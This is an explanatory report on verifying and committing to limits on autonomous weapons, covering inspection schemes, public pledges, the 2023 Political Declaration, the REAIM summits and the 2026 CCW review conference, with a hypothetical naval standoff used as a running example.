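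Better inspection technology may help less than one would hope. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, improved AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them infer unrelated secrets from the same data. The most promising proposals are therefore meant to answer one narrow question, as the missile sensor was.

### Sealed records of human approval

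Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They proposed checking after a particular attack whether a person had approved it.

In their scheme, the console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack the target. The weapon will not work without personal codes from both the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps stored on physical keys. The government keeps the recording, while a tamper-resistant device beside the console stores only the time and a cryptographic hash of the recording. They call this device a "glass box" because everyone knows how it works.

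A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. Reconstructing the file from its hash is practically impossible, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Inspectors from an international organisation would regularly collect the hashes of the government's recordings. If someone later accused the government of an autonomous attack, it could hand over the recording, and the inspectors would check that its hash matched the one they had collected.

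A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the identifying code from the console. If the weapon had received the code and the console's time stamp was earlier than the shot, a command from that console could have caused the shot.

This would be useful evidence after the incident in the strait. If the recovered northern boat had logged a shot but no console had logged a command, the southern government would have strong grounds for suspicion. But if jamming cut the link just after the operator approved the shot, the boat might fire without receiving the code, and the northern government would have to rely on the console's record alone.

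A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recording since the console made it, but not that the recording was originally genuine. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The hash also does not show how carefully the operator looked. An operator who approved every suggestion within a few seconds would still leave a valid record, although the video might later embarrass the government.

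The scheme discloses little in peacetime. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the database would find only gibberish, though the time stamps would presumably show when weapons had fired. The government would also have to register every remotely operated weapon and admit inspectors to check the boxes. The simplest way to cheat would be to keep some weapons off the register. A government could also refuse to produce a recording and cite military secrecy, which would look suspicious but would not prove that it had cheated.

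A follow-up paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That is plausible for a programme with factories and test ranges, but less so for a hidden mode in weapons that the government has already declared.

### Looking inside the weapon

*AI Verification*, a CSET report (Mittelsteadt 2021), proposes inspecting the weapon itself, but much less of it. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting, firing and so on. The owner could keep most of them closed, and inspectors would assume that AI was running in those. They would examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The drone would pass if a command to fire could come only from a human operator, and fail if one could come from a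 closed subsystem.

A small program between the subsystems could, for example, let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block any command to fire from that AI. Inspectors could read this program much more easily than the drone's whole code. Alternatively, engineers could leave out any physical connection between the AI and the weapon.

An inspection of this kind would show that no AI aboard the drone could fire the weapon on the day of the inspection. It would reveal the design of the firing subsystem, which might help hackers, but it would not reveal the targeting software. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this cleanly. Harack and colleagues note that an automated system ashore could send the command to fire through the channel that inspectors believed was for a person.

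Even then, the northern navy might refuse the inspection because it would confirm to the southern navy that jamming could stop the boats from firing.

A quicker method is to look for the specialised chips that run AI efficiently. This would also reveal less about the weapon's design than inspecting its code. But small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors, and finding an AI chip does not show what it controls. A semi-autonomous boat, for example, may need one to steer or to track a target that an operator has chosen. Mittelsteadt recommends this method only as a first check.

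Mittelsteadt writes that all of these inspections offer certainty only in the very short term, because the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. He therefore suggests several ways to detect later changes.

Inspectors could record a hash of the approved code and check it against a hash of the drone's code on their next visit, or a device on the drone could broadcast a fresh hash from time to time. Neither method would disclose the code, though a navy may not want its boats to broadcast anything during an operation. Every legitimate update would also change the hash and require an explanation. A more serious problem is that if the approved software contained both a human-approval mode and an autonomous one, the crew could switch between them without changing the hash. A government that wanted to cheat might also show inspectors a copy of the approved code while the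 drone ran different code.

The drone's owner could also give inspectors a scrambled copy of the code, which still works but which people cannot read, to compare with the drone's software later. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that experts could undo the best scrambling methods of the time in about a day, so the owner would still risk exposing the code.

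Mittelsteadt's most unusual suggestion is to monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation a running computer gives off. A sensor would record the drone's normal pattern and flag anything unfamiliar, without access to the code. DARPA-funded researchers used a similar technique to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. However, they were helping the computer's owner find intruders, and here the owner may be the one cheating. Ageing circuits, power lines and jamming equipment can also alter the pattern. In the strait, the sensor might raise an alarm every time the jamming began, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

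### Checking 30 drones out of 1,000

Inspectors will rarely have time to examine every weapon. Suppose a government has 1,000 drones and has promised that none can fire without human approval, but 50 of them can. The inspectors choose 30 at random and have a test that never fails. The chance that all 30 are compliant is:

**950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 921/971 ≈ 21%**

The inspectors catch the government about 79% of the time, which is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is somewhat larger than the gain. The result depends heavily on how many violations are hidden and how good the test is.

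| Non-compliant drones | Drones checked | Quality of the test | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | Perfect | 21% |
| 50 | 57 | Perfect | Just under 5% |
| 5 | 30 | Perfect | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | Recognises half of the non-compliant drones it examines | 47% |

These numbers would be encouraging for missiles. A government would need many missiles for a secret stockpile to be useful, and inspectors would be likely to find them by checking a few dozen more sites. A missile that was legal one day would also still be legal the next.

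A single update may change every drone that runs the same software. A government with 1,000 compliant drones could pass an inspection on Monday and make them all non-compliant by Tuesday morning, even if inspectors had checked every one. Mittelsteadt quotes a widely used standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A rival that started building a battleship gave its neighbours years to respond, but an overnight software update might go unnoticed or leave them only a few hours.

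### From data centres to drones

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for checking compliance with rules on AI development and use that involve thousands of specialised chips over several months. Security features in the chips could record what they computed. Monitoring devices could intercept data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power consumption and compare it with the work the owner has declared. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

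If all six worked, inspectors could confirm which models a data centre had trained or run and whether large amounts of computing were unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues want the technical checks to keep models and data confidential. They expect that a determined state could evade those checks, for example by tampering with the chips, until researchers have made substantial progress. A state might also hide a whole data centre.

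These technical methods are hard to apply to a drone boat. A data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and has room for monitoring equipment, whereas a drone boat's processor may operate in hostile waters and be lost at sea. A targeting model small enough to run on that processor may also need far less computing to train than the projects Baker and colleagues have in mind.

Whistleblowers and spies are more relevant, because people build drones and install their software. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Developing a new type of autonomous weapon may involve hundreds of engineers, any of whom could talk, but a few trusted technicians might be enough to enable a hidden mode.

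Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in verifiability today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think rules on data-centre computing could go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that states would use AI for highly sensitive military work, but that assumption is accurate for weapons.

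In one proposed approach, inspectors would test an AI model against the agreed rules, then confirm that the weapon contained that model and no other. To help them confirm this, a chip could report a fingerprint, similar to a hash, of the model it had loaded, or refuse to run a model without a licence. Engineers might also bind a model to a single chip so that neither would work with a substitute. Encryption could let inspectors confirm the match without being able to copy the model.

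Most of this is speculative, and reliable licensing systems for chips do not yet exist. Inspectors would probably need physical access to the weapon, at a site that both sides trusted, to read a fingerprint. Binding a model to its chip would prevent tampering but also rule out the frequent updates that militaries need. A model that behaved well in the inspectors' tests might still misidentify boats in the strait, because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn, AI models can perform much worse in conditions outside their training data.

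Harack and colleagues also consider chips that enforce simple rules during use. Ordinary satellite-navigation receivers already do something similar by shutting down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But a military could study the rules on its own chips and look for ways around them, and it would probably not want a weapon that might shut down in battle.

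Governments are not close to adopting any of this. Harack and colleagues write that, in current discussions, states generally apply their own procedures to their own interpretation of the rules, and others can see very little of how they do it.

### Limits that are easier to check

Outsiders can see a vehicle, such as a boat, more easily than its software, so governments could limit the vehicles. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify. Inspectors would only have to look for armed vehicles without room for a crew, without needing to know how the vehicles select targets. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1930s could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on mechanised armies easier to check, but the economic cost would have been absurd. Militaries that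 depend on remotely piloted drones would object to a total ban on them for much the same reason.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit particular uses if they agreed clearly on what was prohibited and could verify compliance. For autonomous weapons, limits on a weapon's physical features or location are probably the easiest to check.

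| What the agreement limits | How outsiders could check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of armed drone boats | Satellite images, port visits | How the permitted boats select targets; small drones that fit in a shed |
| Range | Fuel tanks, batteries, observed voyages | Autonomous attacks close to home, or from a larger ship that carries the drones forward |
| Class of target | Sensors and warheads; investigation of strikes | Whether a person approved an attack on a permitted target; mistaken identity |
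| Area of use | Radar, patrols, aerial photographs | Everything the weapons do elsewhere |

A cap on numbers can also withstand more cheating than a ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden ones make less difference to the balance of power. Similarly, ten secret drone boats would matter much less to a southern navy that already expected to face 100 than to one that expected none.

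Limits on targets are the hardest of the four to check. Inspectors could confirm from a weapon's sensors that it can home in only on radar transmitters, as the Harpy does, and so cannot target individual people. But a drone with a good camera could attack a warship or a person, depending on its software. Investigators could examine whom it had hit, but they would struggle to tell a forbidden attack from an error.

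In the strait, a limit on where armed drone boats can go may be the most practical. The two governments could agree to keep all of them out of the shipping channel. Southern radar operators could report a violation as soon as a northern boat crossed the line, without knowing which mode it was in or whether anyone had approved its targets. The northern navy would also have to withdraw its remotely piloted boats, including those that honoured its pledge. The southern government would gain some warning time and a safer channel, but would still not know how the northern boats chose their targets elsewhere.

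## Public pledges and the cost of breaking them

No court or inspector can enforce the northern government's public promise to require human approval. The promise constrains the government only if breaking it would anger someone enough to have consequences for the government.

### Who would notice, and who would punish

At home, news of a broken pledge might come from a technician who talks to a journalist, or from a parliamentary inquiry after a fishing boat burns. Voters can punish the leader at the next election, and legislators can do so sooner by holding up the navy's budget. The leader may lose popularity, allies in parliament or the job.

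Abroad, the southern navy might recover a log from a wreck, or an ally that patrols beside the northern fleet might see how its boats behave. Though foreigners cannot vote the leader out, they can disbelieve the next promise, leave joint projects or close their ports. The whole country bears those losses, and a leader close to retirement may not care much about them. According to Patell and Guest, a rival may be inclined to believe a government that has shown restraint before, and such a government also has a reputation to lose.

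If an autonomous boat kills a fishing crew, people will be furious whether or not the government had promised anything. The cost of breaking a pledge is only the extra anger at the broken promise, which political scientists have tried to measure separately.

### Evidence from broken threats

Most research on broken public pledges concerns threats. In 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz published survey experiments in which American adults read about one country invading another. The US president either stayed out from the start or threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, so any difference in opinion came from the empty threat. About 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the threat, compared with 33% for the one who stayed out. This 16-percentage-point gap grew when the president escalated further before backing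 down.

A loss of that size could decide an election. But Tomz's respondents learned of the broken threat from the survey, and they didn't hear a president try to justify it.

In a 2011 article, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the same penalty, known as audience costs, in real crises since 1945 and reported hardly any sign of it. Leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back out. Citizens cared more about whether a policy was right than whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and they worried about national honour even when nobody had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not see a democratic leader's political risks in the way the theory requires. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few cases, where the public was already hawkish.

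Studies of real crises may understate the penalty for backing down. A leader who expects to be punished for it will either avoid making the threat or carry it out, leaving historians no punishment to record. Tomz avoided this problem by assigning the broken threat at random. The problem does not explain away the finding that leaders word their threats to leave themselves a way out, because those words are on record.

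*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) points out that the penalty voters would impose for breaking a pledge works as a signal only if people in the other country recognise it. A government that thinks its rival's elections are a sham will not be reassured by the rival leader's fear of voters.

### Would voters punish a broken promise of restraint?

A pledge about autonomous weapons is an assurance, so the closer test is how people react when a leader breaks a promise of restraint. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) built on Tomz's design to study a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, presidents lost significant support for breaking such a promise, but lost more for abandoning a threat. Quek found a penalty for breaking a commitment to peace in a similar experiment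 in 2017. However, a 2023 attempt to replicate the 2015 result on broken promises of restraint failed, so the penalty may depend on the time and the circumstances.

Even the positive results may not carry over to drones. A promise to stay out of a war protects the voters' own soldiers, but a promise to keep people in control of drone boats mainly protects foreign sailors and passing fishermen, and breaking it might even save northern lives. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish their leaders for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it.

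The domestic reaction would therefore depend largely on how the violation turned out. If the autonomous mode saved a northern ship, the leader could defend using it as prudent. If it burned a fishing boat, the opposition would quote the pledge against the leader in parliament. A pledge probably gives domestic critics a useful argument after a visible disaster, but it does little to deter a quiet violation that works.

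### Reputation abroad

Foreign audiences have their own biases. In a May 2024 online experiment on how a broken commitment affects a country's reputation, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also learned that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

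Learning about the earlier commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Because both groups read about the same build-up, these drops measure the effect of the broken commitment, not of the weapons.

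Americans thus seem to have judged an ally more leniently than a rival. In the earlier example, the northern government's allies accounted for 7 of the 25 penalty points for breaking the pledge. They might impose a smaller penalty if they thought the autonomous boats made them safer too.

The damage was also narrow. Respondents did not become measurably less willing to work with either government, and the gap between China and Japan disappeared on other measures, such as trust in the government. If foreign ministries react like these respondents, a government that breaks a pledge on drones will have a harder time getting others to believe its next promise, but they may still cooperate with it on most practical matters.

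In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants about the broken commitment. Outside an experiment, a changed firing mode is easy to miss, unlike a massive build-up. The measured penalties are therefore those a government might face once it has been found out, and they have to be multiplied by the chance of detection to give the expected penalty.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

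The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding pledge that dozens of governments have joined. Its ten measures cover every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll software. Endorsing states should, among other things, take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train operators not to rely on systems uncritically, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also pledge to publicise their commitment and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out.

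None of the measures requires a person to approve a target. The closest measure is on training, which should enable people to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using a system. The text acknowledges that states interpret AI and autonomy differently. It describes both terms but does not specify which weapons count as autonomous.

Outsiders have almost no way to check compliance. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) discuss a measure under which defence personnel should be able to audit how their military's AI was developed. They write that the measure gives nobody outside a state's own defence staff a right to audit. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the Declaration.

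Suppose the northern government had endorsed the Declaration and later switched its boats to autonomous mode. To show a violation, the southern government would have to argue that northern testing was not "rigorous" or that senior oversight was not "appropriate", and the evidence would be in northern files. Even a boat that its operators could not recall because of jamming might comply, because the text mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. Audiences could not identify a breach, so they could not punish the northern government for one.

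Support grew quickly at first. Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the text by 1 November 2023, and the total reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Endorsing states met that month and agreed to set up three working groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria sharing the job of leading them. China, Russia and India were among the military powers that still had not endorsed the text.

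The process stopped after the American change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The endorsing states had also pledged to "pursue continued discussions" with each other. This pledge was the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether meetings take place, but it lapsed anyway. It is hard to identify any consequences for the new administration, perhaps because a different president had made the promise. By late 2026, the Declaration's text remained, but there was no active American-led process to develop it.

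### Three summits and three texts

The Netherlands started a parallel effort in 2023 with a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding text.

| Text | Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
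| Blueprint for Action | Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Pathways to Action | A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | Declined | Declined |

Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives the higher count for 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives the lower. Reuters quoted critics who complained that the Call to Action was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones.

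The Blueprint contained 20 actions. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the language on keeping people involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that India and Israel attended but did not endorse the Blueprint either, and that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

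The organisers wanted the 2026 text to turn principles into practice. The Pathways document (REAIM, 2026) invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons and link each system to the uses they have tested it for. Audit trails could help establish who approved a shot in the strait. But each government would keep its own audit trails, without outside inspectors like those who would collect hashes under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme.

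The Pathways also contain many loopholes. States should share information about their policies "where consistent with national security", and they need only "consider" arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Human involvement should be "appropriate" to factors that include the operational context and the operator's fatigue. A northern government that let its boats fire by themselves during jamming could cite the operational context as justification.

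Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on the day. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine.

### Why the United States and China declined

The US had objected to such efforts in October 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting an earlier one. It warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and American forces, according to Just Security. The resolution came from the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits. In June 2026 the administration still opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but was talking to allies about particular harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating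 on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

China's position is less clear. According to a foreign ministry statement in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, its delegate told the summit that weapons should "always remain under human control" and that the UN should play its part in setting rules. The statement did not explain why China declined to join the declaration. In an unofficial explanation, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would lock in Western advantages, and wanted freedom to develop its own military AI. He added that both powers worried that rivals would break the rules because nobody could verify compliance.

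According to delegates cited by Waldersee (2026) in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, also think that countries unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose.

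### What a refusal reveals

A government that refuses to sign a pledge on autonomous weapons may plan to do what the pledge discourages, but it may also dislike the forum or be unwilling to make a promise when it cannot check whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Its behaviour elsewhere can help to separate these explanations. A government that dislikes the forum should be willing to make the same promise somewhere else, and one that fears cheating should be more interested in a promise that comes with checks. A government with bad intentions may sign any vague pledge, but it will resist checks.

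Dislike of the forum explains much of the American record. The United States endorsed the first two summit texts, then declined the third under a new administration and stayed away from UN talks on military AI in June 2026, as Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026) reported. But the same administration also let the American-led Declaration process lapse, which dislike of the forum cannot explain. Its January 2026 military AI strategy limited constraints on AI to "any lawful use", according to Just Security, which suggests it also wanted fewer restrictions.

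China's refusal is weak evidence that it opposes human control. Its delegate publicly favoured human control at all times, which sounds stricter than the "appropriate" involvement in the text China declined. However, a government making a statement on its own can decide what "human control" means.

Both governments made a related promise elsewhere in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military AI decisions, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This supports the idea that the summit itself was part of the problem. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An opportunistic government could therefore have made it as easily as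 a restrained one.

A refusal to sign can be much weaker evidence of a government's intentions when governments also refuse because they dislike the forum. In the earlier example of 100 governments, a refusal cut the southern government's belief in restraint from 50% to 20%. If many governments dislike the forum, so that 40% of restrained governments and 50% of opportunists refuse, then 20 of the 45 refusals come from restrained governments, and belief falls only to about 44%. When 50 of 85 governments at a summit do not sign, a refusal alone is weak evidence about any one of them.

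### Does vague wording win signatures?

Critics of such texts suspect that drafters remove anything specific to attract more governments and end up with a promise that nobody can break. The Declaration's history partly supports this suspicion. The February 2023 version said that states should design their systems with the ability to deactivate them, but the November version mentioned this only as an example. The drafters also dropped a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Dozens of states then endorsed the softer text, although American diplomats had also had nine months to recruit them.

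Specific wording probably deters some governments from endorsing a summit text, but it is impossible to tell from these three summits how many. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the 2026 process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Support did fall when the drafters tried to be more concrete in 2026, but that text still gave governments many ways out, and the fall came amid a transatlantic quarrel and a change in American policy. The Blueprint of 2024 was more detailed than the Call to Action, and even mentioned nuclear weapons, yet about as many states endorsed it. If Jin is right, vagueness may even have helped to put China off.

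Vague wording makes a pledge less credible. In the earlier model, with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed 20. If the pledge is so vague that there is only a 40% chance audiences will agree that the detected conduct was a breach, the overall chance of punishment falls to 20%, and the penalty must exceed 50.

Extra signatures could make up some of the difference if every endorser helped to punish violations. But if each endorser imposed the same penalty, going from 45 endorsers to 63 would raise the total penalty by only 40%, and the vague pledge needs one two and a half times as large.

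Supporters reply that a vague norm can be a starting point. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges that the Declaration is neither binding nor detailed but presents it as a blueprint for a growing consensus. Steene and Jenks call it "only a first step", and the endorsing states pledged to refine its measures and add others. Governments that have accepted a principle may also find it awkward to reject a clearer version later.

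That argument depends on governments staying involved long enough to make their commitments more specific. The Declaration's working groups lost their American sponsor within about a year of the first plenary. The summits produced a more concrete text, but without the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. According to RSIS, nobody had announced a fourth summit by late February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on and take over some of the Declaration's practical work. These countries could develop clearer standards among themselves, but the standards would do little to reassure a country mainly worried about American or Chinese drones.

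The northern government could make its own pledge more specific without a summit. It could promise that no armed boat in the strait will fire at a vessel unless an operator has selected that vessel, and that any boat that loses its link will hold fire and return to port. It could also promise to publish an account of every shot within 30 days. If no account appeared after a known shooting, people would notice. The government could publish a false account, but that would give journalists and legislators specific claims to disprove.

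## Treaties and negotiating positions

The northern government could also write its promise into a treaty. The treaty could use the same wording, that no armed boat fires at a vessel unless an operator has selected it. But more people would have to agree to it before it took effect, and other governments would gain a legal right to object if the north broke it.

### What a legal obligation adds

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A government signs it, which only obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and later ratifies it, which binds the country. Ratification often needs the legislature's approval. President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, rejected it in 1999. A rival could therefore infer little from an American signature on an autonomous weapons treaty beyond the president's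 own position. Ratification is better evidence, because the government has had to defend the limits at home, perhaps against its own military. An opportunistic government might still ratify if the treaty also restricted its neighbours.

Many treaties also require changes to domestic law. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires its members to punish violations as crimes. If a country's parliament passed a similar law on autonomous attacks, a technician told to install a hidden firing mode would have a legal reason to refuse and a stronger case for reporting the order. A new prime minister also could not drop the rule simply by announcing a change of policy.

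Parties to a treaty can also make claims against each other. The southern government could demand that the north stop a violation and make amends, and after a serious breach it might be able to suspend its own obligations. Suspension would be a poor remedy here, because international law does not let states suspend the rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, and a southern navy that responded with its own autonomous attacks would endanger the same fishermen.

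Precise legal wording makes it easier to agree on what counts as a breach. The vague pledge in the earlier example needed a penalty of more than 50, because audiences had only a 40% chance of recognising a breach they had detected. If a treaty raises that chance to 90% and the chance of detection stays at 50%, a penalty of about 22 is enough. But if outsiders detect only one breach in ten, even the precise treaty needs a penalty of about 111.

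The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard warning against treating treaty membership as proof of restraint. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ratified it while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

### The long road to a draft

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework for separate protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. It has five protocols (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*), and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is known for banning a weapon before anyone had used it, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 members, but only 111 states had joined the laser protocol by May 2026.

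According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a group of government experts. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed by consensus on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. "Instrument" is a deliberately neutral word for a document that may or may not be binding.

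The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and timing. The northern boats would therefore fall outside the description as long as the navy kept its promise. The elements also call for limits on the types of target, duration and area of an operation, and for a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They state that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

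The group's Dutch chair called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting later that month, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pointed out that the experts had largely restated general principles. They had not agreed to ban weapons that target people, or weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict.

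### Five days and a night in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

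The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued in a working paper that governments could apply such a document at once and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

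Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. It accepted that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. On the opening day of the conference, it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two years earlier, Russia had used a similar objection to force the members to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). This time the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they continued their discussions.

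Most of the bargaining took place in private. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him. The table traces the key phrase through his account.

| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
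| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

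According to Løvold, treaty supporters made most of these concessions to bring in Russia and the United States, and only Russia held out against the two o'clock text. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow that allowed him to agree to any negotiations. The other delegations had no way to check whether this was true or a way to avoid further argument.

### What "elaborate" means

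The adopted text supports Løvold's account of the outcome. 日本時事新聞 read the adopted final document and found no form of the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The experts are to produce an instrument whose legal nature is undecided, and to consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying or developing. They will then recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

The word "elaborate" also appeared in the same group's 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Over five years the task has grown from measures to elements to a whole instrument, but the question of legal force remains unresolved.

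The experts will meet for ten days a year, as the United States proposed, and report in 2028, as Schialer proposed. They must adopt their recommendation by consensus, and the members will follow the same practice when they decide on it, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol at either stage.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, a legal news service. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss description is fair in diplomatic terms, since the group may now draft a complete text for the first time. But the compromise gives almost no evidence of what governments intend to do about the weapons, because they have promised only to attend 20 days of meetings.

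### What a vote reveals

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

The resolution called for an "instrument", not a protocol, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. The 163 votes in favour therefore don't show that 163 governments want a treaty, and support appears smaller when governments are asked to back something more demanding.

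| What governments supported | How many |
|---|---|
| The resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument | 163 |
| A new treaty, according to their published positions | 130 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to one, at the Review Conference | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' draft | More than 70 |
| A one-year deadline for a protocol | About a dozen |

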